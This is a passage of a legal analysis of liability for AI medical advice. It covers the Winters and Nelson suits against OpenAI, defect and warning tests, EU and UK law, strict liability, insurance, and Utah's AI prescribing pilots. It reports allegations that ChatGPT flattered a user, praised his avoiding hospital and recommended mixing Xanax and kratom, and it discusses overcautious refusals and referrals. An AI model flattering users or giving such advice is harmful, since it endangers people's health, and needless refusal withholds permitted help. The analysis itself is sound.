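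Any alternative design has to be safer overall. Under the American Law Institute's commentary, preventing the claimant's injury isn't enough if the new design would introduce equal or greater dangers. An expert who shows that a changed model would have sent Winters to hospital therefore also has to run both versions on a large sample of ordinary conversations and count the missed emergencies and false alarms. Confirming that the fix reduces System A's error rate from 0.3% to 0.2% would take about 39,000 cases for each version.

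Long conversations make even the first half difficult. Much of what Winters typed was a reaction to ChatGPT's earlier answers, so with a safer model he would have typed something else. The expert could instead pick a few critical moments and test how each version would have replied.

### Winters v. OpenAI

Winters's lawyers claim that GPT-4o was defective under both of California's tests for design defect. Their complaint is dated 21 July 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on its claims, so the following account is Tech Justice Law's.

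Winters, 55, began using ChatGPT in June 2024, mostly for general questions and Bible study. He had a bowel condition and felt that doctors had dismissed his symptoms. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT explained when to seek medical attention. Such advice became rarer as the conversations got longer. By March 2025 it was recommending doses of supplements.

On 8 June 2025 a dizzy spell forced him to abandon a sermon. Emergency staff examined him and said he seemed stable. ChatGPT then diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and told him he was already doing "90%" of what a specialist clinic would recommend. Two days later, too dizzy to stand, he crawled to the bathroom and sent ChatGPT a photograph of the floor between him and his recliner, and it explained how to scoot back.

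When Winters mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". Hours before his collapse on 13 July, it told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". Doctors found massive clots in both lungs. They concluded that the embolism had developed because he had moved so little, and that a series of smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. One wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

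The doctors' conclusions suggest that the advice may have caused the clots by keeping him in the recliner, or delayed the discovery of clots he already had. OpenAI could reply that his dizziness would have kept him in the recliner anyway, and that the emergency staff who saw him in person hadn't recognised the danger either.

His lawyers allege these design faults:

- GPT-4o imitated human warmth and the authority of a professional.
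- It flattered and agreed with its users.
- It stored personal details, including his faith and symptoms, and used them to shape its answers.
- It encouraged users to keep the conversation going.
- It took account of only a limited stretch of the earlier conversation (a "compressed context window").
- It had no safeguard that automatically ended conversations during medical crises.

The plaintiffs' risk-utility argument is that the danger of medical misinformation outweighed GPT-4o's benefits and that OpenAI already had safer designs. Their consumer-expectations argument fits the facts poorly, because they plead that consumers would expect a chatbot not to encourage delusions and conspiracy theories during a mental health crisis, which isn't what happened to Winters. They also seek damages as "successors-in-interest", a term for people suing on behalf of someone who has died. These passages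 seem to be left over from earlier lawsuits, and his lawyers can probably amend them. A better argument would be that an ordinary user expects a chatbot to tell a man to see a doctor if he can't stand up.

Two of the eight claims are about design and two are about warnings, with one of each pleaded in strict liability and the other in negligence. The remaining four are negligence based on California's medical licensing laws, unfair competition, invasion of privacy, and a claim that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally took charge of safety testing before the launch and cut it short. One of the licensing laws took effect in January 2026, almost six months after the embolism.

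Besides damages, Winters wants the court to order OpenAI to:

- end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help
- refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment
- destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it
- give comprehensive safety warnings
- pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe

Some of these orders would do badly under the risk-utility test. Refusing every question about diagnosis or treatment would prevent bad answers, but the burden would include losing all the good ones. Ending a conversation in an emergency is useful only if the last message tells the person to call an ambulance.

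Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI pointed to its terms of service and said newer versions are better at recognising when someone needs medical attention. According to The Next Web, the company also said that treating chatbots as the full explanation for medical decisions oversimplifies the issue, and it has since retired GPT-4o. The retirement might make an order to destroy the model less urgent, but it doesn't affect whether the model was defective in 2025.

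Winters's case has joined a group of lawsuits that one San Francisco court is handling together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen Murphy approved the arrangement for 12 earlier suits in February and paused them until a trial judge took over. San Francisco Superior Court titled the order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the title doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

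If the court decides that it isn't, Winters still has his negligence claims over the same design. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, although the court had been unwilling to extend product liability to those features, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains.

### The Nelson suit and which case came first

Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died on 31 May 2025 after taking alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug sold as a supplement. His mother and stepfather sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax and kratom that day. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) describes chat logs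 in which ChatGPT allegedly warned him that mixing sedatives can stop people breathing, then suggested Xanax for his nausea in the same conversation.

The alleged design faults are nearly the same as in Winters's case, and two legal organisations represent both claimants. The Nelson complaint explains the context window more clearly. If the model uses only the recent part of a conversation, it loses its earlier warnings and refusals, and a dangerous request can start to look normal.

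Nelson's parents can also point to a better alternative design. A screenshot from April 2024 allegedly shows ChatGPT refusing to answer his questions about recreational drugs. OpenAI released GPT-4o the following month, and the refusals stopped. If that is right, OpenAI had already sold a safer system, so the parents don't need an expert to devise one. In CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, his mother said the company "took away the programming" that ended such conversations.

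A design that warned about dangerous drug combinations and never recommended one would keep most of the benefit of answering questions about drugs. OpenAI might argue that refusing to answer can also harm people, because someone who is going to take a drug anyway may be safer after reading which combinations can kill. That argument supports giving warnings, but the parents allege that ChatGPT suggested the next drug. OpenAI told CBS News that the version Nelson used is no longer available and that it continues to improve its safeguards with clinicians.

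Winters's suit, filed ten weeks later, was not the first known attempt to make the company behind a general-purpose chatbot pay for wrong medical advice, though Futurism described it that way and The Next Web repeated the description. Futurism itself had covered the Nelson suit in May, in Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student*. The Nelson family's lawyers used much the same words in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, and both suits accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

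Quartz repeats a narrower claim from The New York Times, that Winters's case appears to be the first over harm to someone who asked a chatbot medical questions. That could be true if the claim excludes questions about recreational drugs. Similar suits have followed. David Rosenthal of Washington alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). In another suit, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

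### Failure to warn

Even a well-designed product can be defective if it comes without an adequate warning. In a California strict liability claim, the claimant has to show that:

1. the manufacturer knew of the danger, or could have known of it from the science of the time
2. ordinary users would not have recognised the danger themselves
3. the manufacturer gave no adequate warning
4. the missing warning was a substantial factor in causing the injury

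In a negligence claim, the issue at the third step is whether a reasonably careful company would have warned users.

Winters's lawyers quote OpenAI's notice to users: "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." They argue that it was far too weak because it didn't mention medical emergencies or emotional dependence, and that the reminders to see a doctor became rarer just as he was relying on ChatGPT more. They also cite OpenAI's August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o, which called for more research on emotional over-reliance and on health uses. This helps with the first step, though calling for research into a danger isn't quite the same as knowing about it.

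The fourth step may be the hardest. People at Winters's church had urged him to go to hospital, but he stayed at home. OpenAI could argue that a printed notice wouldn't have persuaded him either. His lawyers could answer that ChatGPT had talked him out of listening to the people at his church, and that he would have been more likely to heed a warning from ChatGPT itself.

Warnings cost little, so a small benefit is usually enough to justify one. If a clear notice led 1 in 20 of System A's 300 injured callers to seek help, it would prevent 15 injuries and save $300,000 a year. But it wouldn't excuse the developer for leaving out the fix, which would prevent 100. A warning also loses its effect if it appears under every answer, including those about minor injuries.

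### The new European test

European law doesn't give claimants two tests. Under Directive 2024/2853, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as a person is entitled to expect, or as EU or national law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but courts consider what the public is entitled to expect, whatever the particular user hoped for. They must take all the circumstances into account, including:

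- how the manufacturer presents the product, and how people can be expected to use it
- the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale
- whether the manufacturer still controls the product after selling it
- safety rules, recalls and other interventions by regulators
- the particular needs of the people it is meant for
- if the whole purpose of the product is to prevent harm, whether it failed to do so

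Several of these factors would count against System A. Its users are ill and may describe their symptoms badly, and its developer can change it at any time. The last of these factors is normally associated with products like smoke alarms, but a system meant to spot emergencies is similar. That factor would be less relevant to ChatGPT, a general chatbot with many other purposes.

The directive doesn't require proof of a safer alternative design, but such a design is still useful evidence. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a case in which a car's side airbags went off after it hit potholes, allegedly causing the driver to have a stroke. The court held, under the German law based on the 1985 directive, that a manufacturer must use the safety measures that are technically possible and reasonable. Making airbags more sensitive saves more people in crashes but injures more people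 when there is no crash, and System A's fix raises the same difficulty.

The biggest changes concern proof. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but she gets more help than under the old directive. Suppose System A tells a woman in Germany that her symptoms can wait, and she is badly hurt:

1. She shows the court her conversation and medical records. If they make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
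2. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that System A is defective. It also does so if System A broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal use.
3. If she proves a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its connection with her injury, is likely. The recitals add that she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

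The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. It isn't clear how courts will apply the obvious-malfunction presumption to an AI answer, because a chatbot that fluently gives dangerous advice appears to be working normally, unlike a bottle that explodes. The presumption could well cover the cough syrup answer, but a subtler mistake would probably need the fourth step.

A developer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product, although member states may restrict this defence. It can't avoid liability through its terms of service.

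The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, which could be important for chatbots. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data, except data used even partly for work. It drops the old €500 threshold for property damage.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. An older AI system can come under the new rules without a new sale, because the recitals treat a substantial modification through an update or continued learning as a new release. Lawyers will probably argue about which updates are substantial, although replacing the model surely counts and correcting a spelling mistake surely doesn't.

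### Wagner on people, rival systems and the whole record

The directive also provides that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so System B's lower error rate doesn't by itself make System A defective. Courts still have to decide what else to compare an AI system with.

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, argues in *Robot Liability* (2019) against judging a machine by what a careful person would have done in the same accident. He is writing mainly about driverless cars. Machines will avoid many accidents that people cause, but they will also have some that a careful person would have avoided. A machine may miss something strange that any driver would have noticed. Under a human standard, System A would be defective in the 250 cases that a competent nurse would have handled correctly, even though it harms 200 fewer people than the nurses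 would.

Comparing an AI system with its rivals causes a different problem. If the safest system on the market sets the standard, all the others are defective, and their makers have to pay for every accident. Even the safest system would become defective as soon as somebody released a slightly safer one. Few companies would want to enter a market under that rule.

Wagner therefore wants courts to judge from the system's whole record whether it causes an unreasonable amount of harm. This makes sense for software, because a change that protects one caller may alter the answers to the other 99,999. But the woman with the cough would get no compensation if System A's overall record is good enough, much as under Diamantis's test.

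It also leaves open what counts as unreasonable. A record of 300 harmful errors in 100,000 enquiries can be judged only by comparison. The most useful comparison is probably with the record System A would have had with the fix, which is 200 errors plus any needless hospital visits the fix caused.

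## Strict liability for AI errors without proof of fault or defect

Even in strict product liability, the claimant has to prove a defect, so the court must again consider safer designs and users' expectations. A rule that didn't require proof of a defect would be much simpler, and no court would have to decide what to compare the system with. Each of the 300 callers whom System A harms in a year would show that its answer was wrong and that following it injured her, and the developer would pay $6 million in total.

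English law has no general rule of strict liability for AI errors. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, a law firm's summary of the taskforce's earlier draft, explains that without negligence, the person who suffered the loss normally bears it. American law starts from a similar position, although some state bills would change it for AI. Claimants therefore look for existing exceptions that courts might extend to AI.

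### Abnormally dangerous activities

One exception covers abnormally dangerous activities, and the standard example is blasting with explosives. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) quotes the American Law Institute's two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

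Medical advice from a chatbot probably fails both conditions for an abnormally dangerous activity. Even with the $1 million fix, System A harms 1 caller in 500, but nurses harm 1 in 200 and nobody considers a nurse line abnormally dangerous. An activity is in common use if a large fraction of the community does it or if it is pervasive there, like a gas company's pipelines. Chatbots seem to be in common use by either definition.

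Shavell, a Harvard law professor, thinks the second condition is a mistake. Strict liability gives a blasting firm the same reasons to be careful whether it has no competitors or a hundred. Exempting common activities also means exempting many that injure the most people. Shavell traces the condition to the Institute's advisers in 1938 and finds no other country that has it. French courts, for example, have held people strictly liable for harm done by things under their control since a 1930 ruling about a delivery truck that hit a girl. (That rule covers physical objects, so a chatbot's false sentence might fall outside it anyway.)

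Without the second condition, a claimant would still have to show that advice is dangerous enough for strict liability. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies advised the European Commission to reserve strict liability for technology that may typically cause significant harm. The group mainly meant vehicles, drones and robots in public places, above a certain weight and speed. It doubted that the rule suited even a surgical robot, which stays in one room with patients whom other rules protect. The rule would suit a chatbot even less.

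### Treating the machine as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for its employees' careless mistakes at work, even if it hired and supervised them well. If a hospital gives a nurse's job to System A, it seems natural to make the hospital pay for System A's mistakes too.

In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues that the people and companies that control an AI system should be strictly liable for its errors, because they can buy insurance and will choose and monitor the system more carefully if they have to pay. Employers are normally not liable when an employee is pursuing her own business. Lior would drop that exception for AI systems, because they exist only to carry out the tasks their makers gave them. This last argument is more convincing for System A, which does one job, than for a general chatbot whose developer never had most of its uses in mind.

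The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected the analogy with vicarious liability. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce reasoned that vicarious liability makes one legal person answer for another's wrong. An AI system isn't a legal person, so its user can't be vicariously liable for its errors. A hospital would still be vicariously liable for a nurse who used AI carelessly.

A hospital has to pay for a nurse's mistake only when the nurse's work fell below competent practice. To treat System A as an employee, a court would need a standard for judging its conduct.

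The EU expert group proposed a standard that changes as machines improve. A court would first judge the machine as it would judge a human helper. Once machines prevent harm better than people do, the court would compare the machine with similar technology that its operator could be expected to use. After long discussion, the group reached no final conclusion, but it found this answer the most convincing and cited Abbott for it.

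Its example is a hospital's surgical robot. If the robot makes a cut twice as long as a surgeon's, misconduct is easy to establish. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robots would make, the court should ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, just as it might ask about an X-ray machine.

Suppose a hospital uses System A for 100,000 callers. Under the human standard, it would owe $5 million for the 250 errors a competent nurse would have avoided. But System A already outperforms the nurses, so the court would compare it with System B. System A would make 300 errors and System B 200, but not necessarily the same ones, so System B would have avoided between 100 and 300 of System A's errors. If the hospital should have bought System B, it would owe between $2 million and $6 million. If System A was a reasonable choice, perhaps because System B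 cost far more, the hospital might owe nothing.

This second stage looks much like negligence in choosing equipment. It has the same drawback as Abbott's comparison between machines, because the woman with the cough could lose her claim. The group wanted to prevent victims from getting less compensation than they would after a similar human mistake, but at this stage its own rule could produce that result.

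### Duties that a hospital can't hand over

The taskforce did accept that the hospital could be liable by a different route. Some organisations owe a non-delegable duty, meaning they can hire somebody else to do the work but remain responsible if it goes wrong. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a girl suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority could owe her such a duty. These duties are rare but can arise in schools, prisons and care homes, according to *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026).

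Hospitals owe their patients a non-delegable duty of care, so an NHS trust is liable for a defective diagnostic tool. According to Mandagere, the taskforce's reason is that diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken responsibility for providing. A&O Shearman adds that the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The taskforce added this analysis after its consultation but kept its view on vicarious liability.

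The two positions are consistent. Vicarious liability requires that someone else committed a wrong, which an AI system can't do. A non-delegable duty belongs to the hospital itself, so the court can ask whether the patient got the care the hospital owed her, whoever or whatever provided it.

It is less clear how far this applies when nobody was careless. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the usual case as one where the contractor was negligent and the hospital or school has to pay. If System A's developer left out the fix, the hospital's position is similar. If the developer bought the fix and System A still harmed 200 callers, the hospital could argue that it owed its patients careful treatment and that everyone involved had been careful. The taskforce's reference to a "fault" in the tool doesn't settle whether an unavoidable wrong answer is enough to make the hospital liable.

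The hospital may also be unable to recover any of the damages from the developer. It can claim a contribution only if the developer is liable for the same injury, and a careful developer of standalone software may not be. This matters less to the patient, who can still sue a solvent hospital. Someone who consults a general chatbot at home has no hospital to sue and would struggle to show that the developer had taken on responsibility for their care.

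### Several companies behind one answer

A hospital may buy System A from one company, which builds it on another company's model. The caller may know that the answer was wrong but not which company's part of the system failed. The expert group would let her recover all her damages from any of them, a form of common-enterprise liability, if the companies supply a "commercial and technological unit". To decide whether they do, a court would look at joint marketing, how much the parts depend on one another, and whether they work only in that combination. A caller with a $20,000 injury could sue the hospital for the whole amount, and the companies would then divide the cost.

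She would still have to show that at least one part caused her injury in a way that makes somebody liable. The rule spares her from identifying the company, but not from proving fault or defect. The same limit applies to an English principle that the taskforce thinks courts could use for AI. In its example, two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, negligently pollute a river. Neither discharge would have been harmful alone, but both plants can be liable because each materially contributed to the damage.

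For technology that does warrant strict liability, the expert group would place it on the operator with more control over the risk. The hospital decides when to use System A, but the developer can change the system's answers overnight with an update. That suggests the developer should usually pay, even if the hospital's name is on the website.

Lior also recommends market share liability, which American courts developed for a pregnancy drug called DES. Years later, women whose mothers had taken it couldn't find out who had made the pills, so manufacturers paid in proportion to their sales. This rule would work badly for Systems A and B. They handle equal numbers of callers, so each developer would owe half of the $10 million that their 500 errors cost. But System A causes $6 million of that harm and System B causes $4 million, so the safer company would subsidise the more dangerous one. Courts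 have mostly confined the rule to identical products, and two chatbots that give different answers to the same question aren't identical. A saved conversation will usually identify the company anyway.

### Precautions and the amount of activity

The economic case for strict liability is that whoever pays for all the harm has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. System A's developer would buy the fix because it costs $1 million and saves $2 million in damages. No caller would have to prove that she was one of the 100 people it would have protected, and the court wouldn't need to know that the fix existed. The developer would also buy any other precaution that prevented errors for less than $20,000 each, including some that no expert witness would have thought of. A company liable only for negligence has little reason to pay for care that courts can't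 observe.

Strict liability could produce a very cautious chatbot that sends far too many people to hospital if the developer pays for missed emergencies but not for needless visits. In the earlier variation, the fix also sent healthy people to hospital, at a cost of $1.5 million, and so did more harm than good. A developer that didn't have to pay for those visits would buy the fix anyway.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, added that a negligence rule can lead people to do too much of a risky activity. Under that rule, a careful driver doesn't pay for the harm to pedestrians he still hits. In Shavell's later example, a trip requires $50 worth of care and creates $70 of expected harm to others. The trip is worth making only if the driver values it at more than $120, but under negligence he will make it if he values it at more than $50. Strict liability makes him take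 the other $70 into account. Courts can't easily do this through negligence, because they would have to decide which trips people should have skipped.

With the fix, each enquiry to System A carries $40 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would have to recover that $40 through its price. But the people at risk are the developer's customers, and Shavell treats customers differently from pedestrians. If customers know the risk, they will take the $40 into account, and a negligence rule works just as well. If they underestimate the risk, they will consult System A too often, just as diners will eat out too often if they don't realise how often restaurants give people food poisoning.

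This makes strict liability attractive for AI advice, because callers have little chance of learning the error rate and chatbots sound confident when they are wrong. But Shavell points out that strict liability corrects such misjudgments only where money can make up for the loss, which it cannot do for someone who dies after underestimating the risk.

### Does strict liability discourage safer machines?

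Abbott thinks it does, and the example supports him up to a point. If the callers have similar complaints, the figures are:

| Per 100,000 enquiries | Nurses, in negligence | System A, strictly liable | System A with the fix, strictly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to callers | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| Damages | $2.5 million | $6 million | $4 million |
| Cost of the fix | none | none | $1 million |
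| Damages plus fix | $2.5 million | $6 million | $5 million |
| Harm that callers bear themselves | $7.5 million | none | none |

A hospital that paid these bills itself would owe $25 per enquiry with nurses and $50 with the repaired System A, so switching would save it money only if System A were more than $25 per enquiry cheaper to run. But the nurses cause $100 of harm per enquiry and the repaired System A causes $50, so the switch would be worthwhile overall even if System A cost up to $50 more per enquiry to run. Strict liability for machines alone would therefore block some worthwhile replacements. It probably wouldn't block a chatbot that costs pennies to run, since replacing a nurse's time could easily save more than $25.

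Abbott concedes that strict liability gives manufacturers a stronger reason to improve their machines, but thinks replacing people matters more. Suppose a person and a computer each drive 10 billion miles, and the person kills 100 people while the computer kills 10. Making the computer ten times safer would save 9 lives, whereas replacing the person with another copy of the computer would save 90. That is a good reason to care about adoption. But Abbott's own test wouldn't remove the disadvantage here, because System A's developer would still owe $3 million to $4 million after the fix, more than the nurses owe.

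The most direct solution would be to make human advisers strictly liable as well. Nurse lines would then owe $100 per enquiry and System A would cost $50 in damages and precautions, so hospitals would have the right reason to switch. But the nurse lines' bill would rise from $2.5 million to $10 million. Some lines might close before anything replaced them, and it would be hard to persuade doctors and nurses to pay for injuries that no competent colleague could have prevented.

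Shavell denies that strict liability suppresses useful activities, because an activity worth more than the harm it does can pay for that harm. He makes an exception for activities that also benefit outsiders. If a blasting job does $5,000 of harm and brings the community $1,000 of benefits, he would keep strict liability and add a $1,000 subsidy. System A would need a subsidy of $75 per enquiry to cancel its disadvantage, because that is the uncompensated harm callers would have suffered with nurses. The subsidy would cost $7.5 million a year, and the amount would be wrong for people who would otherwise have asked nobody.

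Even without a subsidy, prices could reduce the hospital's incentive to keep the nurses. System A's callers get full compensation, while nurses' callers bear an average of $75 of harm each. If callers understood this, they would pay up to $75 more for System A, and the hospital's incentive to keep the nurses would disappear. In practice, few people know how often nurses make mistakes, and the hospital or an insurer often chooses for them. Still, Abbott's claim is weaker for advice than for cars, because callers can sometimes choose who advises them, while pedestrians don't choose the cars that put them at risk.

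### Why information is a hard case

Prices work less well if a chatbot is free or charges a flat monthly fee. A right answer about chest pain may save the user's life, but the developer earns no more from it than from a recipe. A wrong answer could cost the developer $20,000. Shavell mentions a milder version of this problem, in which a railroad can't charge everyone in a town what its service is worth to them.

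A developer can avoid the cost most easily by refusing to answer. In the earlier breakdown by type of complaint, expected damages are $240 for a hard question and $40 for an easy one. A strictly liable developer that can't charge more for hard questions would refuse those first. Callers who then phoned a nurse would be safer, since the nurses in that breakdown are better than the AI at hard complaints, but callers who gave up on getting advice might not be.

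Chatbots can also give an almost unlimited number of wrong answers. An explosion injures people nearby, but chatbots answer questions about pensions, train times and wild mushrooms, and a wrong answer to any of these could harm somebody or lose them money. HSF Kramer notes that English law has no general duty to avoid careless statements. Making companies pay for careful statements that turn out to be false would be a large step beyond that.

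Strict liability seems most defensible for bodily injury caused by a system that a company sells for a particular job. Shavell observes that the threat of serious injury gives people a strong reason to protect themselves whatever the liability rule. People have less reason to guard against losing money if they will get it back. If Air Canada had to refund everyone its chatbot misled, even customers who could easily have checked the answer, fewer of them would follow the link to check. A defence of contributory negligence would help, but the court would then have to judge whether the customer had taken reasonable care.

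### What insurers would cover

Under strict liability, System A's developer could expect to pay about $6 million a year, and an insurer could charge slightly more than that to cover it. The fix would reduce expected claims to $4 million. An insurer that knew about the fix could offer a lower premium to a developer that made it, or refuse to cover one that didn't. Lior hopes that insurers will encourage safer behaviour while courts and legislators catch up, but warns that insured companies may take less care and that the riskiest ones may be the most eager to buy cover.

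A bad software update could also double System A's errors overnight and produce $12 million of claims in a year, whereas one tired nurse affects only her own callers. If many hospitals use the same model, their insurers could all face claims at once.

Insurers have responded in opposite ways. Lior reported in 2024 that companies such as Munich Re and Vouch were already selling cover for AI risks. In April 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system performs worse than the insurer expected from its initial assessment. The policy compares the system with its own earlier performance, so it might not pay for System A's usual 300 errors but might pay if they suddenly rose to 600. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, offered them optional wording for general business policies that excludes injuries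 arising from generative AI. A hospital with that exclusion could owe its patients compensation for System A's mistakes and have no insurance to cover it.

The EU expert group thought compulsory insurance becomes more suitable as the possible harm grows and the operator becomes less able to pay for it. It also suggested compensation funds for people who win their claims but can't collect. Either would matter most when the developer is small, because a right to $20,000 without proof of fault is worth little if the company that owes it is bankrupt.

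## Standards set in advance by statutes, regulators and contracts

Courts apply these liability rules after someone is hurt, so a developer learns whether its system was safe enough when a judge or jury decides, perhaps years after release. Legislators, regulators or the parties to a contract can set a standard before the system is released.

An advance standard usually determines whether a company may offer an AI system and what it must do first. Officials apply the standard to the system as a whole, so they can use an error rate or a set of tests. A court, by contrast, decides whether one company owes one person money, and it can read exactly what that person typed. The advance standard gives developers more certainty. It also protects people who would never sue, including those who never learn that the system's advice was wrong. But officials have to predict which dangers will matter,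 and a new model can make their predictions outdated within months.

A company that meets a standard set in advance can still lose in court. In American negligence law, breaking a safety statute can be enough to prove carelessness if legislators wrote the statute to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, but complying with it is normally only evidence of care. If legislators want compliance to protect developers from liability, they have to write that protection into the law.

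### "Careful and competent human drivers"

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to publish principles for deciding whether a vehicle can safely drive itself. Under section 2, the principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer than they would be without such vehicles. Ministers can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the principles.

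In June 2026 the government was still consulting on a draft through the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets a standard equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The department considers this stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard was too low for machines. The department answered that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would probably delay vehicles that make roads safer.

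The draft has no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle has met such a target, collision rates vary between roads, and the figures would be available only after the decision to authorise the vehicle. The department instead lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

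The phrase could work for some advice. In the invented example, competent nurses would make 375 harmful errors per 100,000 enquiries and System A makes 300, so it is at least as safe as careful and competent nurses. The nurses who actually answer the phones make 500, so replacing them with System A would also make callers safer overall. But a regulator who followed the department and tested behaviour could reach the opposite conclusion, because in 250 of its 300 errors System A misses something a competent nurse would have noticed, and well-chosen test calls would reveal that.

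The department expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible, but the example of System A shows that a good overall safety record doesn't prove careful behaviour.

A regulator could write a behavioural test for System A without much difficulty. The test could require the system to ask about breathing, send people with certain symptoms to hospital, and keep to that advice when a caller plays down the symptoms without adding new facts. Two of the draft principles for vehicles would also transfer well. The first is to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. For System A, the equivalent group might be callers writing in a second language. The second is to operate only within the system's limits, so System A would pass a caller to a nurse when it can't judge the case.

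A general chatbot is much harder to test this way. Drivers all follow the Highway Code and take roughly the same test, but a chatbot may be asked about pensions, wild mushrooms or chest pain. "Careful and competent" would mean something different for each subject, so the regulator would need either a separate test for each profession or a rule about which subjects the chatbot must avoid.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

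Utah specifies how much human checking a system needs, and reduces it in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs one-year agreements that suspend parts of the licensing rules for a named company. Its first for prescriptions, with a company called Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers renewals of 192 drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets out three stages of review:

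1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system can issue new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. It prescribes only topical treatments and refers severe cases to a doctor. Physicians stay involved in the first 100 prescriptions, review the next 400 after they are issued, and then check a sample, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the sampling is weekly.

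These numbers are large enough to expose a very bad system but too small to establish a low error rate. If System A went through the same stages and physicians recognised every harmful error, they would have a 74% chance of finding none in the first 100 cases and a 47% chance of finding none in the first 250. A system with ten times the rate of harmful errors would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without one. Testing on this scale may be enough for acne cream, where most mistakes do little damage, but it would be a weak basis for letting a system decide who needs an ambulance.

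TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI in the renewal pilot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the rest. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and 31% overcautious. So out of 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed about 65 that a physician wanted to look into further and referred about 87 unnecessarily.

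This is a rate of agreement, not an error rate. Physicians also disagree with one another, and the figures don't show how often a second physician would have wanted more information about the first one's renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's own physicians did the reviewing, that the sample was small, and that the state has begun an independent review. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The company had rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". A physician still had to authorise every renewal then, so the lack of incidents partly reflects the physicians' work.

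The agreement promises "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care and lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark, but sets no minimum figure, so the company knows what to measure but not how well the AI must do. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that officials approve the benchmarks before signing and publish them so that people can see the standard. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) describes its task as evaluating whether a company can use AI "safely enough", which leaves the threshold to officials' judgment.

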